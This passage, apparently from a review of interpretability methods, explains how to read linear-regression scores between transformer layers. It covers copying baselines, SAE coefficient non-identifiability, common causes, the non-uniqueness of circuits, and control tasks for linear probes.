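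### How much copying can score

Let h again be the earlier activation and u the update, so that the later activation is h′ = h + u. Suppose that u has a quarter of the variance of h, and that no entry of u is correlated with any entry of h. If the variance of h is 1, the variance of h′ is 1.25. The identity map predicts that h′ equals h apart from a constant, so its error is the variation in u, and

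R² = 1 − 0.25/1.25 = 0.8.

Because h has no linear relation to u, no linear map can do better here, and a regression from h to u would score 0. The same layer therefore scores 0.8 or 0, depending on whether the target is the whole activation or only the update.

The score also falls as the layers get further apart, largely regardless of what the layers compute. If k layers each add an update of this size, and the updates are uncorrelated with one another too, copying scores 1/(1 + k/4). That is 0.67 after two layers, 0.50 after four and 0.25 after twelve, even though all of the original content is still present.

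Predicting u is usually the harder test. As explained earlier, both fits make the same errors, so the scores differ only through the variance of the target:

R²(update) = 1 − [1 − R²(activation)] × Var(h′)/Var(u).

Predicting u, the change the layers make to h, is a more informative test than predicting the later activation itself, because copying h forward amounts to predicting a constant u, which scores 0. Any score above 0 has to come from a linear relation between h and u.

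### A linearity of 0.99

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) report the best-known high score in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. They centre the activations at two neighbouring layers, scale each layer's activations so that their squares sum to 1, and subtract from 1 the smallest total squared error that any linear map can achieve. This score equals pooled R² on the rows used to fit the map. It was close to 1 in every decoder they tested, including models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, and they give 0.99 as the main figure.

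They then subtracted each layer's input from its output and scored the update instead, and linearity fell significantly. They attribute the drop to the effect shown in the arithmetic above, that a layer's update is small compared with the residual stream it joins. If an update makes up 2% of the later activation's variance, a map with a score of 0.99 could fail to explain half of the update's variance.

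In another experiment, Razzhigaev and colleagues trained small language models with an extra loss term that favoured similar directions for activations in neighbouring layers. The layers became more similar, but the updates became less linear. The researchers suggest that the models made up for the lost variety with more non-linear processing, but they did not test this.

### High scores for the update

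A layer's update can still be mostly linear. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture and found that a fixed linear map of the incoming state accounts for about three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream. Oskin interprets this linear part as upkeep that keeps the stream organised, and suggests that only a few components produce any one prediction.

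A layer that mostly rescales earlier content can look as if it computes something new. Suppose the earlier activation h has a variance of 1, and the layer halves it and adds a little of its own, so that the update is u = −h/2 + e, where e is uncorrelated with h and has a variance of 0.05. The update has a variance of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, and a linear map from h explains 0.25 of that, so R² is 0.83. The later activation, h/2 + e, also has a variance of 0.30, and a fitted map scores 0.83 on it too, while the identity map scores 0. Someone who compared only these scores could mistake the shrinking of h for a substantial transformation.

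The variance a good linear map misses may also matter more than its size suggests. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) approximated layers with maps that use only the current token. Yoo fitted a separate map around each activation from its nearest neighbours, which is more flexible than a single regression. The predicted updates pointed in almost the same direction as the real ones. When Yoo replaced the layer's result with the prediction, the model's output tended to change more where the prediction error was larger, with average rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.91 in four Pythia models and 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Yoo concludes that the important computation is concentrated in the part the maps miss. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, since a larger error of any kind would probably disturb the output more. Adding random errors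 of the same sizes would be a useful comparison.

### Depth profiles of single feed-forward blocks

Whipp's scores avoid the copying problem because the target is only what a feed-forward block adds to the residual stream. They still range from 0.22 to 0.996.

| Block (numbered from zero) | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
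| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

GPT-2's scores peak in block 2, where a single outlier direction dominates the pooled score, and are lowest in block 8. Pythia's scores are lowest in block 1 and rise steadily from block 6 onwards. Over all twelve blocks, the correlation between the two profiles is about −0.2, which is closer to unrelated than to opposite, though Whipp's description of them as opposite does fit the middle of the networks. Pythia's profile is more like llama-160m's, with a correlation of about 0.7, even though Pythia and GPT-2 both use GELU and llama-160m uses SwiGLU.

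The table supports Whipp's conclusion that the activation function does not determine how linear a block is. Whipp also concludes that linearity is learned and not architectural, but this is harder to establish from these models. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width and depth, but Oskin points out that Pythia models run attention and the feed-forward block in parallel on the same input. In GPT-2, the feed-forward block also receives attention's output. Differences between the profiles could therefore come partly from the architecture. Comparing several training runs of one architecture would be a cleaner test.

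The profiles do not depend much on the text. Whipp repeated the survey on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, fitting new maps each time. Within each model, the block scores on the new texts correlated with those on Wikipedia at 0.95 to 0.99. R² changed by 0.03 to 0.07 on average, and by about 0.20 at most. The same blocks are therefore close to linear on three kinds of English text, but because Whipp refitted the maps, these results don't show that a map fitted on Wikipedia would work on the novel.

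If Whipp had scored the whole stream instead, copying would have hidden most of the variation in the table. For example, if the output of GPT-2's block 8 had a tenth of the stream's variance, the block's score would rise from 0.22 to about 0.92.

### Scores across several layers

In *Activation Transport Operators*, Szablewski and Masiak (2025) use the score to separate features that the residual stream carries forward from those that later layers build. They fit regularised linear maps from earlier to later layers of one language model, at the same token position. For each SAE latent at the later layer, they project the true and predicted activations onto the latent's decoder direction and compute R² between the two projections. Many features at layer 10 scored above 0.95 when the map started one or four layers earlier. Scores were lower over longer distances and generally lower at deeper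 layers.

A high score can mean that the layers in between carried an existing feature forward or that they formed a new one as a linear combination of earlier features. Szablewski and Masiak take it as a sign of linear transport, though they note that the score doesn't show which occurred. They take a low score as a sign that the layers created the feature by non-linear computation, but it can also mean that attention brought the content from another token, which their maps miss because they use only features from the same token.

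For layer 21, the average score was lowest when the map started ten layers earlier, and it rose again for starting points further back. This rise doesn't fit the simple picture of copying, in which uncorrelated updates pile up on the original content and the score only falls with distance. Szablewski and Masiak can't yet explain it.

They also estimate that 2,198 directions of the stream take part in linear transport into layer 10 from the layer just before, and 1,291 from ten layers before. The formula for these counts measures how evenly predictability is spread over the directions, not how strong it is. If every direction were predictable with an R² of just 0.01, the formula would count them all.

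### Training dictionaries on the remainder

Poduval and colleagues fitted a linear map from each selected layer to the next, then trained each later layer's SAE on what the map missed. They used layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, and layers four, six or eight apart in Gemma-2-9B. In both models, the maps explained a large fraction of the variance in the later layer's activations. In Gemma, the average R² fell as the distance between layers grew.

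Poduval and colleagues rebuild a later activation by applying the map to the reconstruction of the previous selected layer and adding the SAE's output, so errors at one layer carry over into the next. On Pythia, their reconstructions explained between 78.0% and 86.4% of the variance, depending on how many latents were active, which is less than the 82.3% to 90.2% explained by ordinary SAEs.

The new method did better on cross-entropy, the model's average loss when it predicts the next token. The unmodified Pythia model has a loss of 2.260. The loss was 2.398 when all four layers were replaced by reconstructions computed from clean activations, with 320 latents active per layer. In this setting, the new method had a lower loss than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level. When later SAEs instead received activations that earlier replacements had already altered, ordinary SAEs did better with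 very few active latents, and the new method did better with 160 or 320. In Gemma, under this harder condition, the new method increased the loss by 0.743 to 1.093, compared with 1.591 to 2.371 for ordinary SAEs.

So the reconstruction that captured less variance preserved more of the model's behaviour. Poduval and colleagues conclude that removing the predictable part directs the dictionary towards content that later layers use. The result may also be partly due to how layer 18 is reconstructed, since the new method combines active latents from all four selected layers, whereas an ordinary SAE uses only that layer's own latents. The new dictionaries usually did worse in a test of removing an unwanted attribute without damaging the rest, so the remainder isn't a better target for every purpose.

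### Ridge regression between SAE pre-activations

Kaneko and colleagues' regression between neighbouring layers gives much lower scores. With ordinary SAEs, R² was between 0.287 and 0.325 across eight language models. Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers, reached 0.383 to 0.437. The method that trains latents to predict those at the next layer averaged 0.587 over the eight models, with 0.543 for GPT-2 Small.

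These scores are compatible with the linearity of 0.99 because the two measures weight directions differently. Razzhigaev and colleagues pool the raw entries, so the few with very large variance dominate. Kaneko and colleagues standardise their features, which gives thousands of directions with little variance the same weight as the large ones. They also tested copying alone by passing the earlier activation straight to the later layer's encoder. This scored 0.323 on average, so their method removes (0.587 − 0.323)/(1 − 0.323), or 39%, of the error that copying leaves.

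The extra training does not explain the improvement. On GPT-2 Large, a control with the same schedule but the dense later activation as its target scored 0.374, compared with 0.600 for the full method. The network did not become more linear either, because its weights never changed. If the encoders lose no information, the predictors under every method are equivalent to the same earlier activation. Then, apart from effects of the ridge penalty, the new encoders can raise R² only by reading directions of the later activation that are easier to predict. Content that the stream carries forward is an obvious candidate, and scoring the same latents on the update alone would show how much of the gain comes from that content.

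### Baselines for a high score

Copying is the first baseline to try, but the halving example shows that it can be too weak. Allowing one free scale factor and one constant per feature makes it fairer, because the regression then gains no advantage when a layer merely rescales old content. If the two layers' features come from different dictionaries, the researcher can pass the earlier activation through the later encoder, as Kaneko and colleagues did.

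The next baseline uses only the current token's identity and position. This information enters the stream at the start, so an upstream feature may predict a downstream one only because both depend on the current token. The simplest version predicts, for each token, the target's average over the training rows with that token. Suppose this explains 60% of a target's variance and the upstream features explain 65%. The upstream features may then remove only an eighth of the error left by the token baseline (5 of the remaining 40 percentage points), even though 65% looks high on its own.

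These averages are noisy for rare tokens. One solution is to pull the averages towards the overall mean, as ridge regression does. Another is to put each candidate token at the same position in many texts and average the resulting states, as Oskin does for a different purpose. Researchers can also keep the token constant. In a BERT experiment, Yom Din and colleagues replaced the word at the chosen position with a mask token, so every row had the same token there. The token's identity therefore can't explain their scores, although its position still could.

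An untrained network with random weights is a demanding baseline because it has the same residual connections, so copying works from the start. Razzhigaev and colleagues followed several models through pretraining and found that the linearity of the whole activation gradually decreased in all of them. A trained network's score may therefore be high but still lower than it was before training.

Random feed-forward blocks can also be close to linear. Suppose a block's inputs have 768 entries of variance 1 and its weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. The values entering the GELU then have a standard deviation of about 0.55. If they are roughly normal, a linear map explains about 81% of the variance of the block's output, because GELU curves only slightly over this small range. Ten of GPT-2's twelve trained blocks score below that. A score of 0.7 or 0.8 for a trained block would therefore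 not show that training had made it linear, and training could even have made it less linear.

If X is a hand-picked set of upstream features, it should also predict better than random sets of the same size from the same layer. In a stream that varied equally in all 768 directions, 100 random directions would predict a typical other direction with an R² of about 0.13. Real streams vary less evenly, and in some models one or two directions account for most of the variance. If a single direction accounts for 80% of it, almost every reading of the stream mostly reflects that direction, and ten random readings would predict another with an R² of about 0.78. The same score from ten hand-picked features would therefore not be evidence that they predict better than random ones.

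For SAE latents, the random sets should also match the chosen set in how often their latents are active, because a set of latents that are almost always zero is too easy to beat. Drawing many random sets gives a range of scores for comparison. If the chosen features score well above that range, they contain information about the target that most features at that layer lack, though the chosen features and the target may still share an earlier cause.

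## Why the coefficients do not identify the computation

The fitted matrix B has one coefficient for each pair of features, but a large coefficient does not establish a connection in the network, even when the upstream features predict a downstream feature much better than copying, token identity or random features do. Many other sets of coefficients may predict just as well. Even if the coefficients are unique, the predictor can have no effect on the target.

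### Correlated predictors

Take two upstream features, each with variance 1, and a target whose noise around the best linear map also has variance 1. With n independent rows, the standard error of either coefficient is about

1/√(n(1 − r²)),

where r is the correlation between the two features. With 1,000 rows, this is 0.03 if the features are uncorrelated and 0.22 if r = 0.99. In the second case, a feature whose true coefficient is zero can easily get an estimate of 0.2 or −0.2.

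Estimating two coefficients adds only about 2/n, or 0.2%, to the expected squared error of the predictions, however correlated the features are, because the errors in the two coefficients mostly cancel. The sum of the coefficients has a standard error of 0.03, while their difference has a standard error of 0.45. The predictions depend mainly on the sum because the two features are nearly equal on almost every token. If the true formula is y = x₁, one sample of text might give 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂ and another 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂. Both predict well, but a researcher who drew a circuit from the coefficients would get a different one from each sample.

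More text solves this problem, since about 50,000 rows would bring the standard error back to 0.03, but real activations can require far more. The covariance matrix in this example has a condition number of 199, compared with about 3 × 10⁷ for the inputs to GPT-2's block 1 in Whipp's study. At that value, the standard error along the direction of least variance is about 5,500 times the standard error along the direction of most variance.

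### More latents than dimensions

With SAE pre-activations, no amount of text helps, because, as noted earlier, they are all linear functions of a smaller activation. They have the form a = Wh + b, where h is that activation, with d entries, b is a vector of constants, and the encoder matrix W has m rows, one for each latent, with m larger than d. There are then non-zero vectors v for which Wᵀv = 0, and for any activation h,

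vᵀa = vᵀWh + vᵀb = vᵀb,

which is a constant. Adding v to the coefficients therefore shifts every prediction by the same amount, and the regression's own constant absorbs the shift. In Kaneko and colleagues' regression for GPT-2 Small, m is 12,288 and d is 768, so each target has at least 11,520 independent directions in which its coefficients can change without affecting any prediction, on any text.

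For example, suppose h has two entries, h₁ and h₂, and an SAE has three latents with pre-activations h₁, h₂ and h₁ + h₂. The target is also h₁ + h₂. Each row below gives perfect predictions.

| Coefficients on h₁, h₂ and h₁ + h₂ | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 2, 2, −1 | 9 | 5 |

Ridge regression with a very small penalty picks the third row, which has the smallest sum of squares. The lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute values and sets many coefficients to exactly zero, picks the first. The lasso solution looks more like a circuit, but it depends on the scale of the latents. If the encoder divided the third pre-activation by four, that latent's coefficient in the first row would have to be 4, and the lasso would pick the second row. The network would be the same, so the difference comes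 only from the method.

For each target, ridge regression chooses coefficients that are the dot products of the latents' encoder directions with a vector g, which is the same for all latents. If the researcher standardises the columns, the encoder directions are rescaled. All 12,288 coefficients for a target therefore come from the 768 entries of g, and a latent gets a large coefficient if its encoder direction points along g, whether or not the network uses that latent's content. The data can determine only the combined map WᵀB from the raw activation to the targets.

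This exact ambiguity usually disappears after the sparsity step, but the coefficients on latents that tend to be active together still have the large standard errors described above.

### Large weights on features without the signal

A coefficient can also be misleading even when it is unique and precisely estimated. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from brain recordings that applies equally to networks. The target is a signal s. One feature is x₁ = s + d, where d is an unrelated disturbance, and the other is x₂ = d. The regression recovers s exactly as x₁ − x₂, so both features get weights of the same size, although x₂ contains nothing about s and only helps by removing the disturbance from x₁. If d has four times the variance of s, x₁ alone scores an R² of 0.2, x₂ alone scores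 0, and together they score 1.

The feature without the signal can get the larger weight. In a second example, Haufe and colleagues separate two experimental conditions using two measurements, only one of which differs on average between the conditions. The optimal linear classifier gives the other measurement twice as much weight, because the noise in the two measurements is correlated. Including the measurement with no average difference raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

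Their remedy is to convert the weights into a pattern, which consists of each feature's covariance with the predicted value. In the first example, the pattern is positive for x₁ and zero for x₂. They also simulated recordings from 64 channels and measured how closely the weights and patterns correlated with the true distribution of the signal over the channels. The correlation was 0.44 for the weights of an unpenalised classifier, 0.65 with a penalty on absolute values and 0.76 with a penalty on squares, so even the penalised weights were not a good guide to where the signal was. The correlations for the patterns were between 0.96 and 0.99.

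For plain least squares, the pattern is the same as each feature's covariance with the target, which a researcher can compute without a regression. It shows which features carry information about the target, but not which ones the network uses. It could even hide a real connection. If the network computes the target by subtracting x₂ from x₁, the weight of −1 on x₂ is correct and the pattern's zero for x₂ is misleading. Riggs and colleagues' output latent for "said" without a recent quotation may be an example, since their map computed it by subtracting one latent from another. But the regression would give the same weights if the network obtained s from somewhere else in the residual stream.

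### A common cause

The toy network in the introduction had two neurons that held the same temperature, only one of which fed into the target. A noisier version shows what happens to the coefficients. Suppose the residual stream carries a property z with variance 1. An upstream feature x equals z + e, where e is unrelated content with variance 0.25, and a downstream feature y reads z directly from the stream, so y = z. Regressing y on x gives

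slope = Cov(x, y)/Var(x) = 1/1.25 = 0.8

R² = Cov(x, y)²/(Var(x)Var(y)) = 1/1.25 = 0.8.

With enough text, the standard error of the slope is close to zero and the held-out score is 0.8. But setting x by hand does not change y, although the fitted formula predicts a change of 0.8 in y for each unit change in x.

A different network, in which x does feed into y, gives the same results. Let y = 0.8x + u, where u comes from other features, is independent of x, and has variance 0.2. The variance of y is then 0.64 × 1.25 + 0.2 = 1, and its covariance with x is 1, as before. If all the variables are normally distributed, the two networks produce the same joint distribution of x and y. Without an intervention, no analysis of x and y alone, linear or non-linear, could then distinguish the networks.

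Regressing x on y instead gives a slope of 1 and the same R² of 0.8, because R² with one predictor is the squared correlation, which is the same in both directions. In the earlier copying example, where a layer added an uncorrelated update with a quarter of the stream's variance, regressing the earlier activation on the later one would also give an R² of 0.8. The order of the layers means that the later activation can't have produced the earlier one, but it doesn't rule out a common cause, because the residual stream can carry z past x.

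If the researcher could measure the common cause z exactly, adding it as a predictor would solve the problem, because z would get a coefficient of 1 and x would get 0. But if the researcher has only a noisy reading w = z + f, where f is independent of z and e and also has variance 0.25, then x and w each get a coefficient of 0.44, and R² is 0.89. x gets a nonzero coefficient because two noisy readings together estimate z more accurately than one. SAE latents are usually imperfect readings too, so a feature with no effect on the target can keep a substantial coefficient even after the researcher adds the latent for the common cause.

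### Attention heads that predict one another

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) contains many real examples of a common cause. An attention module consists of several parallel heads. Each head multiplies the layer's input by its own matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector for each token. The queries and keys set the attention weights, and the values are the content that attention passes on. The experiment used about 30,000 tokens of web text to fit least-squares maps to one head's keys from the keys of other heads in the same layer or earlier ones.

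In Llama-3.1 8B, the five best reference heads predicted another head's keys with an average R² of 0.76. For single pairs of heads, the median R² was 0.57. The best predictors were typically in the same layer, where no head receives another head's keys, so changing one head's keys can't change another's, however well they predict each other. The keys are similar because they are all linear functions of the same input.

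The architecture alone does not produce such high scores. In the same model with random weights, one head predicted another's keys with an average R² below 0.05. In OLMo-2, whose developers released snapshots from training, the key matrices within a layer shared more and more directions as training progressed. The query matrices did so more slowly, and the value matrices hardly did at all.

This growing overlap probably explains part of the increase in R². The uneven variance of a trained residual stream may explain another part, since it lets even random readings predict one another, as shown earlier. Applying random key matrices to the trained model's activations would measure this second part.

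The same work uses the predictions to save memory, by storing keys and values only for the reference heads and reconstructing the rest. This halved the memory needed for keys and values, and lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks by 4.5 to 9.9 percentage points, depending on the model. This doesn't require a causal claim, because a reconstructed key only has to be close to the real one.

### Regression scores for known architectures

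In neuroscience, researchers use similar regressions to decide which artificial network best models a brain area, and some draw conclusions about the brain's wiring from that network. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested this inference by replacing the brain with artificial networks whose architecture they knew. They used ridge regression to predict a target network's activations from those of six candidates. One candidate had the target's architecture but, in all but one case, had started training from different random weights. They scored each candidate by the median correlation between predicted and true activations on held-out images.

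For most target layers, the candidate with the right architecture scored highest. But for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a different architecture did. For example, CORnet-S was the best match for some layers of ResNet18. CORnet-S is recurrent, meaning it feeds activations back into earlier steps of its computation, and ResNet18 is not. Someone who did not know that the target was ResNet18 would have wrongly concluded that it had feedback connections.

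Han and colleagues then asked the easier question of whether the scores could separate networks based on attention from those based on convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image. They compared 14 attention networks with 12 convolutional ones, leaving out the target's exact architecture. The scores of the two groups overlapped for almost all layers. The right architecture was easier to identify with natural images than with pictures of texture and noise, and with deeper layers than with shallower ones.

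These were favourable conditions, with no measurement noise and, in the first test, the right answer among the candidates. The scores therefore contain some information about architecture, but not enough to support a conclusion about a particular component. Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet, an early image classifier, predicted recordings from monkey visual cortex about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet, so a score of that size doesn't show that two systems are built the same way.

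### Several circuits for one behaviour

A similar problem arises when researchers fit a whole formula instead of single coefficients. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, where the sum starts again from 0 after 58. The networks placed the numbers on circles but added them in different ways. Some used the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers and needs multiplication. Others used the Pizza algorithm, which needs only absolute values to average the two points and find the slice of the circle that contains the average.

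"The Clock and the Pizza" isolated single circles in a Pizza network and found that the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's output scores. The Clock formula explained 75%, even though the network did not use the Clock algorithm. A researcher who had considered only the Clock could have taken the 75% as support for the wrong algorithm.

Interventions can rule out many wrong explanations, but several may remain. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. In one network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits that gave the right answers when the rest of the network was removed. For each circuit, there were on average 536 ways to assign a logic gate such as AND or OR to every neuron so that the gates matched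 the activations.

They also tried the opposite approach, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. A match counted only if overwriting the neurons changed the output exactly as changing the intermediate results would change the algorithm's answer. Both algorithms passed, with a total of 159 ways to place them in the network.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, probably because the network then had fewer neurons available for each gate. This suggests that the XOR result is an extreme case. XOR has only four different inputs, apart from added noise, so its answers put few constraints on an explanation. But in a larger network that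 distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, a search of just the last few layers still found 3,209 valid circuits.

### Tests in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for different circuits, or sets of connections, that could each do the same task with all other connections set to zero. Their main task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. They penalised each new set for overlapping with earlier ones. Two of the sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time but shared only 96 connections. That is 4.1% of the connections in the two sets combined, though about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would share.

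In 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every set, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core, but 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly share no connections, and the 11 shared ones reached over 90% accuracy by themselves. Three of them were enough for 86.7%. Removing any one of these three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the search, they still found accurate circuits for each of the task's two sentence patterns separately, but not for both together. These results show that no single connection is essential, but they are weaker evidence that the circuits share nothing important.

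*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. It used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. The tokens came from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed sample. Three searches for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

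Circuits from different bands had different connections, but so did circuits from repeated searches within one band. Connections found only in one band also improved performance in the others, and in every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands didn't reveal separate mechanisms. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the rules. The researchers did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component, so the circuits could still differ at that level.

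Alternatives may also be less common when a model is confident. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This made three small language models rank the intermediate answer above the final one in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12.

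In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model favored the right answer by a small margin, but in only 4 of the 13 where the margin was larger. This may be partly because a small margin takes fewer neurons to overturn, which leaves more neurons for a second subset. Yavuz chose the boundary between small and large margins after seeing some of the data and describes the finding as exploratory. The counts cover only the 12 selected neurons, so subsets elsewhere in the model could also change the answer.

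### When several explanations are acceptable

Méloux and colleagues discuss the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts a system's behaviour and helps people control it. They point to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different quantities but predict the same experimental results. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that their results do not invalidate the search for circuits, as long as researchers treat each circuit as one of many valid accounts.

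The reply works well for the SAE coefficients. All the equivalent sets represent the same map from the raw activation to the target, so they give the same predictions on every text and after any change to that activation. Their predictions differ only if someone changes one pre-activation and holds the others fixed, which usually produces a combination that no raw activation could produce. The reply fails for the common cause, because y = z and y = 0.8x predict similar values on ordinary text but different values when someone overwrites x.

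Whether the reply works for circuits depends on the purpose. Removing either of Chen and colleagues' two sets of connections from GPT-2 lowered its accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. Someone who wanted to disable the behaviour could therefore use either set, but neither would justify claiming that the model needs a particular connection to do the task.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers who want a single explanation use stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal justification for every component that an explanation leaves out. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, since a circuit with one extra neuron may describe an entirely different algorithm.

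## What linear probes show about a network

In a linear probe, the target Y is a property that a researcher has labeled, such as whether a word is a noun, instead of a later feature of the network. The network computes its own later features, but it may never compute the labeled property. If a probe succeeds, the property is decodable from the activation. Researchers have often inferred from this that the network represents the property, meaning that the activation carries the property itself and not just other content from which the probe can compute it. They have then inferred that the network uses the property, but either inference can be wrong.

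### Fitting and scoring a probe

Most named properties are categories, so researchers usually fit a probe by logistic regression instead of least squares. For a yes-or-no property z and an activation h, the model is

P(z = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(wᵀh + b)).

Fitting the probe finds the weights w and the constant b that make the true labels most probable, often with a penalty on the size of w. The probe predicts yes when wᵀh + b is above zero. With more than two categories, each category has its own weights, and the probe predicts the category with the highest score.

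Probes are usually scored by their accuracy on held-out examples, which means little without the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reports probes on BERT that reached 93.5% for named entities and 85.1% for whether a word starts a phrase. Always guessing the most common label gives 86.1% and 59.3%. The entity probe therefore makes 53% fewer errors than guessing and the phrase probe 63% fewer, so the phrase probe improves more on guessing despite its lower accuracy. Another common score is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

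### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task by itself from any activation that identifies the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by comparing a real task with a control task that has random labels. The main real task was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word has in its sentence, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model with recurrent layers. For the control task, each distinct word was given one random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can solve this task only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

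| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, reading at most 10 directions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All four probes predict the real tags about equally well, but the large non-linear one memorises random tags almost as well as it predicts real ones. Its tiny advantage over the linear probe on real tags is therefore weak evidence of anything non-linear in ELMo. The linear probe also memorises a lot, which is possible because word identity is easy to read from the activation.

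Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4, versus 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from easier access to word identity.

Selectivity does not measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the network. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task does not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best way to solve the task is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reads properties out by prompting the network instead of attaching a classifier. This method scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, although another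 test had ranked it as the probe least likely to learn the task by itself. The network, and not only the probe, can therefore contribute to accuracy on random tags.

An alternative is to measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, counting a more complex probe as a longer message. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes this measure and reports that, unlike selectivity, it doesn't require tuning the probe's size.

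### Shortcuts other than word identity

Belinkov noted that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it was unclear how to extend them. Recent work adapts the control to the shortcuts available in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will let the model solve a task when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using only the position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, so they use more than position.

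When the positive and negative examples come from different sources, a probe can use any difference between them. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model saw particular texts in training. An earlier probe of this kind reached an AUROC of about 0.70, but one of its two sets of texts dated from before the end of the training data and the other from after. Such sets differ in topic and style, so a classifier can separate them well without using the model. When both sets came from the same dataset, the earlier probe scored only 0.52 to 0.54. Braun therefore counts only how far a probe outperforms a classifier based on the surface differences between the texts.

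### Untrained networks as a baseline

Control tasks change the labels that the probe is trained to predict. Another control randomises the network's weights instead. Belinkov's review cites several studies in which probes decoded a considerable amount from networks with random weights, because random layers still pass on information about the input.

The same control applies to SAEs, whose latents get their names after training. A language model reads the texts that most activate a latent, writes an explanation, and then uses it to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activate the latent. The accuracy of these judgements is the latent's automated interpretability score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, computed these scores for SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.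 They used the ordinary trained models, the same models before training, and copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, the vector that normally identifies the token.

In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. A high average score therefore does not show that an SAE has found something the network learned. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on one-layer transformers and on chess games in which trained networks did clearly better.

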